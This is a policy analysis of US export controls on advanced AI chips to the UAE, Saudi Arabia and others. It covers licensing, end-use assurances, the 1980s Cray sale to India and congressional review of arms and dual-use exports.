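Sales of H200 chips to a Singaporean bank and to a Chinese internet company now fall under standards with the same name. The sale to the Chinese company requires more proof, but its seller has a list of what to show, which the bank's seller does not.

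### The Gulf approvals, May 2025 to May 2026

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, and several large chip deals followed within days. Nvidia said it would sell Humain 18,000 of its GB300 Blackwell chips as a first step. The United States and the UAE announced a framework for cooperation on AI. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) says the framework included a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

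A framework between governments does not authorize shipments, which still need licenses, and for months few chips moved. American companies received licenses first, while G42 had to wait. Microsoft disclosed that it had received licenses in September 2025 to ship chips to its own data centers in the UAE, with computing power equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s.

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that G42 and Humain had received approval to buy the equivalent of "up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The usual reading is 35,000 for each company, although the statement does not use the word "each". GB300 is Nvidia's name for a module with two Blackwell processors, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 70,000 processors, but most accounts count 35,000.

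On the smaller count, the approval was modest compared with what the two governments had announced in May. By the Middle East Institute's estimate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, 35,000 chips would fill about 7% of the first Abu Dhabi data center. That is also about a third of the 100,000 a year that Reuters had reported for G42. A cautious licensing agency would probably treat a new buyer in roughly this way, starting with enough chips to be useful but few enough to limit the damage if something went wrong.

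The Commerce Department was less cautious about timing, announcing the approvals before it had finished working out the terms, or at least before it was ready to describe them. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but added in the same statement that BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements". This may be one reason the first deliveries to the UAE reportedly came only in May 2026, six months after the approval and a year after the president's visit.

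The department cited American leadership in AI and the partnerships with the two governments as its reasons. It did not discuss either company's record with sensitive technology, an obvious question for G42 given the reports of its past ties to Huawei.

### The UAE's promotion and the approved list

The UAE's move into Country Group A:5 took effect on July 10, 2026, without a public comment period. Besides the military partnership, BIS cited the country's support for Operation Epic Fury and its commitment to preventing diversion. It also called the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and noted that BIS keeps an export control officer there.

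Countries in group A:5 normally qualify for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception (STA), which lets a seller ship many sensitive items without an individual license if the parties meet certification and record-keeping conditions. For the UAE, BIS limited STA to buyers on a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the regulations. The supplement also names the buyers exempt from the license requirement for AI chips.

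| On the list | AI chips without a license | STA for other sensitive items |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud computing company | Yes, until April 6, 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes |

Approval for the government agencies does not extend to state-owned companies or contractors. The rule automatically covers the American companies' subsidiaries, but not G42's other subsidiaries. An American cloud company that is not on the list, such as CoreWeave, has to apply to join it or seek licenses like any Emirati firm.

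The Emirati armed forces are an odd entry in the first row, since the controls exist largely because of the chips' military uses. BIS evidently regards these forces as a partner to equip. They can now buy any number of the most advanced chips without an application, while an Emirati university outside the government needs a license to buy even one.

BIS's explanation of the rule gives G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027, to "become U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule never defines the phrase. If it means registering a new holding company in Delaware, G42 could do that quickly, and little about who controls the chips would change. If it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is what BIS usually looks at, G42 might have to move its management or leave Emirati control. The binding text is stricter than the explanation because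 it ends both companies' approval on that date unless BIS publishes a notice, so G42 would still need BIS to act even if it became a U.S. company under any definition.

The penalty for missing the deadline is mild, though. G42 would go back to applying for licenses like other Emirati companies, under a presumption of approval. Approvals would be slower and less certain, but G42 would probably keep its supply of chips.

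BIS made a weaker commitment to a third Emirati company, the investment fund MGX, stating that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers. MGX is not on the list, so its suppliers still need a license for every sale. The promise seems to add little now that all UAE applications have a presumption of approval.

### What the list speeds up, and what it removes

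Before July 2026, each of G42's suppliers had to submit a purchase order, wait for the departments to review it and stay within the licensed quantity. Now a supplier can ship once it has checked that the recipient and the end users are on the list. This makes a considerable difference to a company building a data center in stages, with dozens of deliveries over several years.

The paperwork was a small burden. BIS expected the July rule, which covers many items besides chips, to eliminate about 50 applications a year and save applicants 25 hours and $950 in total. The listed companies benefit mainly because they can order chips, hire contractors and sign up customers without wondering whether a U.S. official will object weeks into a review.

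Those 50 or so applications were also occasions for the government to look at a sale, and several of the questions it used to ask disappear:

- **How many chips?** The November 2025 approval had a ceiling. The list has none, so G42 can buy 350,000 chips as freely as 35,000.
- **Where will they go?** The address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved", and a note tells exporters that an approved company may receive items at any of its addresses in the UAE. The note mentions only STA, which neither company can use, but nothing else in the list ties the chips to a site.
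- **Has anything changed?** With individual licenses, officials could respond to new intelligence about G42 by holding up the next order. Now they have to take it off the list, which is a public act and a diplomatic event.
- **Does another department object?** No one has to ask before a shipment.

To get a company listed, an applicant asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS then has five more days to tell the applicant. The rule does not mention the Departments of Defense or Energy, or any right to appeal. In the ordinary procedure, Defense could take an objection to a single server to the president, but it has no formal role in a listing decision that may cover hundreds of thousands of chips. It can presumably still give its views through the National Security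 Council.

BIS has an older, quite different program for approving buyers in advance, called Validated End-User, which it designed for companies in China and India. A committee of the four departments must agree unanimously to admit a company but can remove one by majority vote. In August 2025, BIS told the foreign chipmakers with plants in China that they would lose this status and have to apply for licenses again after 120 days. It intended to let them keep existing plants running but not expand or upgrade them. A separate version of the program for data centers ended with the AI Diffusion Rule.

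Listed companies are still subject to the rules in part 744 of the regulations, including those on Chinese military users and, since November, on selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. These rules depend on what the seller knows or ought to know, and they are enforced mostly through the seller's own checks and later investigations, whereas a license requires the government to review the sale beforehand. The July rule also does not require anything like the monthly reports that BIS now requires when a supplier uses the exemption for American companies in Malaysia or Singapore. G42's earlier promises on security and reporting may still bind it, particularly for chips it bought under the old licenses, but the published list does not repeat them.

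The best argument for the list is that BIS has few people and should spend their time on buyers it knows little about. Microsoft has a lot to lose from breaking American law, and another review of it would probably find nothing that earlier ones missed. This argument is strong for the eight American companies but weaker for G42, which had little record to judge because it received its first chips under the new approvals only about two months before BIS put it on the list.

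Other governments would like similar treatment. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if the United States offers comparable terms to more partners. Singapore's ministries are already exploring how to arrange "trusted access" for the country's companies, according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. Singapore could make much the same security case as the UAE, given its defense ties and its authorities' work with BIS, but it cannot as easily offer investment on the same scale.

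### Investment pledges and private business ties

The administration is open about the link between Emirati investment and American chip sales. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announces the approvals for AI chips and in the next sentence notes that the UAE has reaffirmed its investment commitments, including matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2025 that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had held back Nvidia's sales to the UAE until the Emiratis finalized their investments.

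Critics object that export licensing decisions are supposed to be based on security. A data center that the UAE pays for in Texas does nothing to keep the chips in Abu Dhabi from being misused. If investment counts, a rich government with weak controls can win approval ahead of a poorer one with good controls, and a buyer that has paid for its access may expect the United States to overlook small violations. Congress showed some concern about mixing money and licensing in the 2018 Act, which forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering an application. Some of the same worries apply to an investment in a private project, although it is not a fee in the ordinary sense.

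The administration argues that the investments also serve security. Advanced chips are scarce, and it wants most of the world's computing power to be in the United States. The July rule describes the access it gives Emirati buyers as coming "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout", and the matching investments are meant to ensure this. A country with a great deal of money in American data centers also has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington. These are reasonable points about whether to have a partnership with the UAE, but they do not help an official decide whether a particular company will keep its chips out of Chinese hands.

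The accusation about private business is more serious and centers on Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who chairs both G42 and MGX. In May 2025, the month of the AI framework, MGX was using a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, had founded World Liberty the year before. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

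The White House denies any conflict of interest and points out that the president's children manage his businesses through a trust. World Liberty denies that the sale of the stake had anything to do with chips. The New York Times, which investigated the Binance investment and the chip agreement in September 2025, found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one in return for the other.

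The timing suggests an exchange but does not prove one. The administration had other motives for selling to the UAE, including the military partnership and Nvidia's wish for new markets, which would explain the approvals reasonably well. It also approved the same number of chips for Humain, which Sheikh Tahnoon does not own. The promise to MGX is harder to explain. MGX was the one investment fund BIS named for favorable treatment, BIS gave no reason for naming it, and the fund's dealings with the president's family business had already caused the controversy.

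Outsiders are unlikely to settle the matter from the licensing record, because BIS's regulations keep information about license applications confidential unless a senior Commerce official approves its release. The departments' recommendations would show whether anyone at Defense or State objected to the G42 license and whether they did so over security, but the officials who could release them serve in the administration that granted the license.

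## What buyers and their governments promise

Licensing records are confidential, so much of what buyers promise in return for chips is also hidden. These promises, called end-use assurances, can cover who will use the chips, where and for what purpose, and whether the owner may resell them or let outsiders use them. The buyer can give an assurance in a statement, BIS can write one into a license, or the buyer's government can give one to the US government.

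### Statements, license conditions and government commitments

| | Buyer's statement | License conditions | Government commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The purchaser and the company receiving the goods | BIS writes them, and the seller accepts them by using the license | A minister or ambassador, or a trade ministry for a single shipment |
| User and use | The buyer describes its business and its plans | BIS names the permitted users and can ban particular uses | Often broad, such as no nuclear use |
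| Location | The delivery address | Can be a single site with its own security rules | The country as a whole |
| Resale | None that would break US rules | None without BIS's permission | The government controls reexports under its own law |
| Access by third parties | Usually not covered | BIS can limit remote customers | Covered in general terms, if at all |
| After a breach | A ban on further purchases, and prosecution if US courts can reach the buyer | Fines, prison or loss of the license | Diplomatic protest, fewer licenses or a worse Country Group |

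BIS's standard form for the buyer's statement is the BIS-711, on which the buyer also promises to report any change of plan. Some license exceptions require a written promise too. For example, an exception for software and technology in BIS's July 2026 rule requires the recipient to give a written assurance about reexporting what it makes with the software or technology.

A buyer can easily sign a misleading statement about how it will use a product. In the 1990s Russia's atomic energy ministry said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modeling. The minister later admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that the ministry would use one to "confirm the reliability" of the country's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. American officials can seldom count on a buyer to correct its statement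 before the sale.

If a buyer lies and the goods arrive, the seller is much easier to punish than the buyer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) records that an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts of breaking US export laws and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. BIS can put a foreign buyer on the Entity List, which restricts its future purchases but does not affect the computers it already has.

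License conditions are usually more detailed and carry heavier penalties. Under the 2018 Act, a willful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. The civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which could mean billions of dollars for a large chip order. Microsoft says it had to do substantial work on cybersecurity and national security to meet the conditions of its Biden-era licenses for the UAE. Those licenses let it bring in the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips.

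The US government can also drop the conditions. In October 1995, experts from five federal agencies voted against selling a Cray supercomputer to Israel's Ministry of Defense because it was going to a secret site. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* reports that the government later approved the sale, after a higher computing threshold had removed the need for a security plan. Conditions on the UAE were dropped in a similar way in July 2026. Just Security points out that the limits on Chinese remote access to Emirati data centers were in export licenses that no longer applied. The November 2026 rule restored a limit on large-scale Chinese use, this time by regulation.

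A government commitment brings in officials who can enter the buyer's premises. India's Directorate General of Foreign Trade makes such commitments through an import certificate, under a memorandum with the United States. The rules behind the certificate require the importer to use the goods itself and to get the directorate's permission before exporting them. The United States gains local enforcement, but it has to trust Indian officials to carry it out and has no court to go to if they ignore violations.

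### The Cray sale to India

In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American supercomputer while it bought most of its weapons from the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986, reports that India wanted the machine to forecast the monsoon. A supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while weaker machines took more than 150. A supercomputer could also help to design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, and American officials feared that the technology would reach Moscow.

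The United States and India already had a general memorandum on technology transfer, which the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian research institute, dates to December 1984. The institute notes that India first gave an assurance against nuclear use. The memorandum did not settle what safeguards a supercomputer needed, and the negotiations took nearly three more years.

Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi treated the supercomputer sale as a test of American trust. The CIA's *Indo-US Relations* (1986) judged that he had staked his own prestige on it. It also judged that India wanted a more balanced position between Washington and Moscow, and would use its access to American products to get better terms from European and Japanese suppliers. India showed interest in a Japanese supercomputer, and in November 1986 the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing over the sale. Washington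 soon complained that the Japanese were not following them.

American negotiators wanted their own people to operate the machine and to make surprise inspections. India objected that both would infringe its sovereignty, and by December 1986 Washington was widely thought to have dropped the two demands.

In October 1987 the United States and India signed one agreement on the sale of a Cray supercomputer and another on guidelines for future computer exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. India got the one-processor XMP-14 for $20 million instead of the two-processor XMP-24 it had asked for.

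The Indian government had to defend this purchase in parliament. In its written answer, Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), it explained that Washington did not consider the XMP-24 "releasable", but that the smaller XMP-14 used identical processors and exactly the same technology. If that was right, selling India the smaller model did little to stop Soviet engineers from learning how a Cray worked. It limited how much computing India could do, much as a cap on the number of chips does now.

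Safeguards at the site were meant to protect the technology. The meteorologist Jagadish Shukla, who set up the machine, recalled decades later in ThePrint's *Indian-born scientist wrote to Obama on fossil fuel lobby* that high fences and armed guards surrounded the building, and that only Cray employees and American citizens could enter the computer room. His account seems to conflict with reports that Washington had dropped its demand for American operators. But the 1986 deal was tentative, so the demand may have returned in another form before the signing, and barring Indians from the room is not quite the same as having Americans run their forecasts. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* partly supports Shukla, describing the machine as under direct US security until 1994.

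The restrictions on use seem to have held. Auerbach (1993), a newspaper article on the sale reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), mentions Indian press reports from May 1992 about engineers who wanted to use the weather computer for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. They were turned away. Cray, which wanted to sell India another machine, cited this as proof that the safeguards worked. It is fairly good evidence, because the engineers had a strong claim on a computer their own government had paid for, but it covers only one machine in one guarded room.

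India accepted the terms but hoped for better. In a letter to President Reagan, held by the National Security Archive (1987), Gandhi called the model offered a "precursor" of greater cooperation and hoped for a quick upgrade. Cray built a second supercomputer, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but American officials spent two years arguing over its safeguards. India withdrew from the deal in December 1992, and the $10 million machine stayed in Wisconsin as a test bed for spare parts.

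By then India had spent another $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, easily available computers. According to Auerbach, the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than the best Crays. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two research institutes in Russia. India could also use it in its nuclear program without anyone's permission.

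Americans disagreed about whether this was a failure. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for both trade and nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin of the Wisconsin Project, which opposed such sales, argued that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to buy. The policy probably slowed India down, since the Param took up to three years to build. But the safeguards covered only the Cray, and the United States ended up with no say over the computers India used for its most sensitive work.

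### G42's break with China

G42 made its first known promises to the US government before Microsoft invested in it. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that the company held talks with BIS in 2023 and agreed to reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment. Neither side published the terms.

What the company did next is better documented:

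- In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, which it had used in its data centers, according to Fortune (2023).
- By February 2024 its technology fund had sold all its investments in China. DailyAI's *Abu Dhabi-based AI firm G42 cuts ties with Chinese firms* (2024) mentions a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.
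- That month Xiao also said that the company no longer needed "any physical China presence", as BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported.

These steps are worth more than a signed promise because G42 gave something up before it got the chips. The removal of Huawei servers is harder to confirm than the sale of shares, which leaves records with other parties, because it is known mainly from the company and from unnamed officials. NDTV reported in July 2026 that a CIA officer had quietly hinted to Emirati officials which of G42's Chinese links worried Washington, and that the company later removed the Huawei equipment. If this is right, American intelligence was both setting conditions for G42 and helping the company meet them.

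In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake and a seat on the board. With the investment came an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite the name, the parties are Microsoft and G42, and the two governments were only consulted. Microsoft describes it as a binding framework "between two private companies" that holds both to US standards or better on:

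- cybersecurity and physical security
- export controls and technology transfer
- data protection and responsible AI
- checks on who their customers are

The deal also required G42 to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, according to a New York Times report cited in Silicon UK's *White House Says Microsoft’s G42 AI Deal ‘Positive’ As It Ousted Huawei*. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the partnership for pushing out Huawei, according to Fortune (2024). The Biden administration thus got a commitment it wanted through a private contract, with an American company on the board to monitor compliance.

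### The May 2025 framework and the Saudi commitments

The United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI in September 2024 and announced a much larger framework during President Trump's visit in May 2025. According to the White House's summary, the UAE committed to build or finance US data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE, bring its national security regulations closer to American ones, and protect US technology from diversion.

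Washington would reportedly allow the UAE up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In return, the UAE made investment and security commitments. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* noted at the time that the announcements left unclear who could use the chips on site and for what. The joint working group did not meet until March 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*, ten months after the signing and two months before the first chips arrived.

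The UAE has since added to its promises. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* lists the Pax Silica declaration, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains that the country joined in January 2026. It also describes G42's pilot of a "common operating picture" meant to show American officials in real time who is using its chips. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, praised this as a "voluntary framework". Because it is voluntary, G42 can presumably end it.

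Saudi Arabia's commitments are less clear. In November 2025 it signed a memorandum on AI with the United States, which the White House said would give the kingdom American systems while protecting the technology from foreign influence. The same week, the Commerce Department approved chips for Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not list. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute was still urging the department to publish them, arguing that chipmakers and data center operators could not plan around rules they had not seen.

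| Assurance | Parties | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding on China, 2023 | G42 and BIS | Press reports |
| Assurance agreement, April 2024 | Microsoft and G42 | Microsoft's list of topics |
| AI framework, May 2025 | US and UAE governments | Official summaries, with the chip numbers from press reports |
| AI memorandum, November 2025 | US and Saudi governments | Official summaries |
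| Security requirements, November 2025 | BIS with G42 and Humain | The Commerce Department's statement that they exist |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | BIS alone | The full text, which contains no list of Emirati promises |

Some of this is reasonable to keep private, because a detailed security plan for a data center would help anyone who wanted to break into it. But that does not explain why the public cannot read the basic terms, such as whether a Chinese university may rent time on the machines.

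### Can anyone enforce these promises?

Some of the Gulf promises are legally binding, but they don't always bind the party that matters, and the party that cares most can't always enforce them. A license condition binds whoever acts under the license, and BIS can enforce it. The agreement between Microsoft and G42 binds both companies, but the US government is not a party to it, so Microsoft would normally have to take G42 to court over a violation. Microsoft would be reluctant to sue because it expects to have put $15.2 billion into the UAE by the end of 2029, but it could hardly ignore a serious violation because it needs Washington's goodwill for its own exports. The framework between the two governments seems to be a political commitment that no court can enforce.

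Someone also has to notice a breach. According to Middle East Eye, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US agencies had learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached Huawei and helped extend the range of Chinese air-to-air missiles. The alleged transfer came before G42's known promises, so it did not break them. The report suggests that American intelligence can detect such transfers, although nobody can say how many it missed. Outsiders may learn of a transfer long after the agencies do, in this case about three years later.

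The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, argued in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) that the news should slow chip sales. The Commerce Department approved chips for G42 less than four weeks later. Officials had presumably already weighed the intelligence, and G42 had cut many of its Chinese ties since 2022. Still, a buyer watching this would not conclude that Washington punishes every lapse.

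A purely self-interested buyer keeps its promise if the chance of getting caught and punished, multiplied by what it would lose, exceeds what it would gain by cheating. In the Cray case, the chance of getting caught was high because Americans controlled the room, but India had only modest American supplies to lose. In the Gulf, by contrast, a breach may be hard to see among hundreds of thousands of chips, but the buyer could lose an enormous amount of future business.

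At the Middle East Institute's ratio, all five gigawatts of the planned Abu Dhabi campus would take about 2.5 million chips, and the first 250 megawatts alone would take about 125,000. A threat to withhold chips should therefore be powerful for the next few years, and China would have to offer a great deal to make up for the loss.

EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026) says that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Much of the software is also American.

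The threat to cut off a buyer weakens as its data centers fill with chips. A buyer with 2.5 million working chips can do without new ones for some time, although it falls further behind each year as better chips come out. Denying spare parts works slowly, because an operator can take parts from idle servers. Cutting off support hurts more if the customer depends on an American company's cloud service, which the company can switch off in a day. It hurts much less if the operator runs its own software and openly available AI models, as an operator secretly serving a Chinese military customer probably would.

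Punishing the UAE for a breach would also hurt American interests. OpenAI and Oracle are partners in the Abu Dhabi campus, the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment, and the Iran war has made American bases in the country more important. Washington would probably be willing to stop shipments over a flagrant transfer to the Chinese military, but much less willing over a late report or a customer with a questionable owner. Small breaches like these are more likely.

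The April 2027 deadline for G42 and Core42 makes a penalty slightly easier to impose, because officials only have to let the deadline pass. June Park, a political economist quoted by EnterpriseAM, nevertheless expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status without restructuring the company, as long as Washington "sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

American majority ownership of G42 would reduce the need for promises. Just Security mentions reports that Emirati officials said the company would become "mostly owned by U.S. investors". According to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company. US courts could reach the assets and careers of American owners and directors, which is a stronger guarantee than a memorandum. But the servers would still be in Abu Dhabi, under the physical control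 of the Emirati state.

### Sovereignty and the price of access

India objected in 1986 that a country does not let foreigners run its computers or inspect them unannounced. The Times of India later blamed "American highhandedness" for the treatment of Indian engineers, and Cray's trade office thought that anger over losing control of the machine had cost the company sales. The objection has some merit apart from national pride. If a government runs its hospitals or tax system on chips subject to American conditions, the United States has a way to interrupt those services, and it can change the conditions after the buyer has paid.

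For the UAE, the question has shifted from data centers to who controls G42. EnterpriseAM says Emirati leaders face a choice between keeping control of this national champion and keeping its supply of chips. American ownership of G42 would also undercut the idea that a Gulf company can be a leading force in AI in its own right.

The United States carries much of the risk if the chips end up helping the Chinese military, so it has a right to set conditions. The usual American reply to buyers who find those conditions humiliating is that they can go elsewhere. India did, so this reply is less useful for deciding which conditions to set. Terms that look strict in Washington can push a proud customer toward a supplier that asks for nothing. The best conditions are probably those that reveal the most about how the chips are used with the least visible intrusion. G42's common operating picture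 is an attempt at this. The company would run the system and American officials would only look at the results, which means they would depend on a tool that the buyer built.

Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reports that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, believes the July loosening of licensing will make AI more secure and that some of the commentary on it was inaccurate. His company gained license-free chips, so he could be expected to take this view. His claim about security would be easier to judge if Core42 published what it has promised to do.

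The UAE has accepted strict terms before. In its 2009 civilian nuclear agreement with the United States, it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, either of which can produce material for a bomb. Its embassy now cites the agreement as evidence that the country can be trusted with American technology. The agreement is public and legally binding, and it allows the United States to end cooperation and demand its material and equipment back if the UAE breaks that promise. The published record of the chip deals contains no comparable terms.

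## When legislatures are told, and whether they can stop a sale

The Commerce Department did not have to tell Congress before it approved chips for G42 and Humain in November 2025. The State Department would have had to notify Congress and wait 30 days before approving a fighter jet sale of the same value. Members of both parties want the rules for AI chip exports to be more like those for arms sales, and Congress may pass a law before the end of 2026. However, the main bill requires notice only for sales to China and a few other adversaries, so Congress would still get no advance notice of most sales to the Gulf or Southeast Asia.

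### How Congress reviews arms sales

Section 36 of the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 requires the executive branch to notify Congress before it completes a large weapons sale. This applies whether the US government sells the weapons itself or licenses a company to do so. These were the thresholds in 2025:

| | Most buyers | NATO members and five other allies |
|---|---|---|
| Major defense equipment | $14 million | $25 million |
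| Other defense goods and services | $50 million | $100 million |
| Construction (government sales only) | $200 million | $300 million |
| Waiting period | 30 days | 15 days |

The five other allies are Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so all seven hedging buyers are in the stricter column.

During the waiting period, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The resolution stops the sale only if it becomes law, which takes the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto. A president is unlikely to sign a resolution against a sale the administration has just proposed, so in practice Congress needs the two-thirds vote.

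Under the 1976 Act, Congress could originally stop a sale more easily, with a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass but which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court undermined this power in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration officials had decided to let Jagdish Chadha stay in the country, and the House of Representatives had overturned their decision by its own vote, as the law then allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. In 1986 Congress rewrote section 36 to require a joint resolution.

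Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions of disapproval, and none has blocked a sale (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Congress came closest in 1986, when it voted against selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. President Reagan vetoed the resolution, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him. To keep enough senators on his side, Reagan had dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the sale, so opposition in Congress still changed what the Saudis received.

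The president can also skip the waiting period by certifying an emergency. The first Trump administration did this in May 2019 for 22 sales worth about $8 billion, mostly to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress passed three resolutions against them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. In June 2025 the Senate rejected Senator Chris Murphy's resolution against an arms sale to the UAE, which he had brought partly because of MGX's dealings with the Trump family's cryptocurrency business.

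Congress has more influence before the formal notice than after it. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, explains that the department first tells the relevant committees about a proposed sale in confidence, typically 20 to 40 days before the formal notice. Committee staff ask for classified briefings and raise concerns. If a committee's chair or its senior minority member places a "hold" on the sale, the department usually doesn't send the formal notice until they have settled the matter.

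No law requires the department to respect a hold, and in February 2025 the administration went ahead with $8 billion in arms sales to Israel despite one. Holds work mainly because administrations want to avoid a public fight with Congress and don't want to provoke it into passing stricter laws.

### What Congress hears about dual-use exports

As of early December 2026, no statute requires the Commerce Department to notify Congress before it licenses AI chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia or the other hedging buyers. Two notice requirements apply to other exports that the department licenses:

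- Section 1754(c) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers countries that the State Department designates as supporters of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea. The government must notify congressional committees 30 days before it licenses goods that could significantly add to such a country's military potential.
- Section 743.5 of the EAR covers "600 series major defense equipment", the most expensive military items that BIS licenses. BIS notifies Congress of contracts worth at least $14 million, or $25 million for favored partners. AI chips are not in the 600 series.

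A law from August 2025 requires an annual report to Congress on license applications, but only those for listed companies in arms-embargoed countries. Congress receives the report after BIS has made its decisions.

Under the 2018 Act, the Commerce Department must give licensing information to the congressional committees responsible for export controls if a chair or senior minority member requests it. A committee can then publish confidential information if it decides that secrecy would be against the national interest. The records on G42's license could therefore come from Congress as well as the administration.

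In November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records for sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 11 the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. Khawam had estimated in March that the rules would allow China nearly 900,000, so the department had approved close to the maximum. The public found out six months later. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

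For the Gulf deals, members of Congress have mostly relied on letters, which can make officials more careful but which officials can ignore. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List. The department didn't, though G42 sold its Chinese investments around that time. In July 2024 two Republican committee chairs, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42 before its partnership with Microsoft went further. The Biden administration later licensed chips for a Microsoft data center in the UAE anyway.

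The Congressional Review Act of 1996 also lets Congress overturn a new rule by joint resolution, with a fast-track vote in the Senate. The act probably covers the July 2026 rule that promoted the UAE and let G42 buy chips without a license, but the president could veto a resolution against it too.

### The supercomputer law of 1997

Congress has required advance notice of fast computer sales before. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which President Clinton signed in November 1997, covered sales to about 50 countries that the government called tier 3, including China, Russia, India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil were in tier 2, which had easier terms.

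In 1996 the Clinton administration had begun letting companies sell fairly powerful computers to civilian buyers in tier 3 without a license. It left the sellers to work out who was a civilian, and American computers soon turned up in Russian nuclear weapons laboratories. Congress responded with a new procedure:

1. The exporter notified the Commerce Department of any planned sale to tier 3 of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second.
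2. Commerce and four other agencies had ten days to object. A single objection meant that the exporter needed a license.
3. After delivery, officials checked on the computer and reported the results to Congress every year.
4. The president had to report to Congress 180 days before raising the speed threshold and 120 days before removing a country from tier 3.

Notices about individual sales went to the agencies that knew the most about those sales. Congress required that it be told in advance only when the president wanted to change the rules, which happened much less often than sales did.

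The act also required the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to study the risks of these exports. In 1998 the auditors criticized the reasoning behind the 1996 relaxation. The administration had relied heavily on a Stanford University study's claim that such computers were becoming impossible to control, and the auditors found that the study lacked evidence for it.

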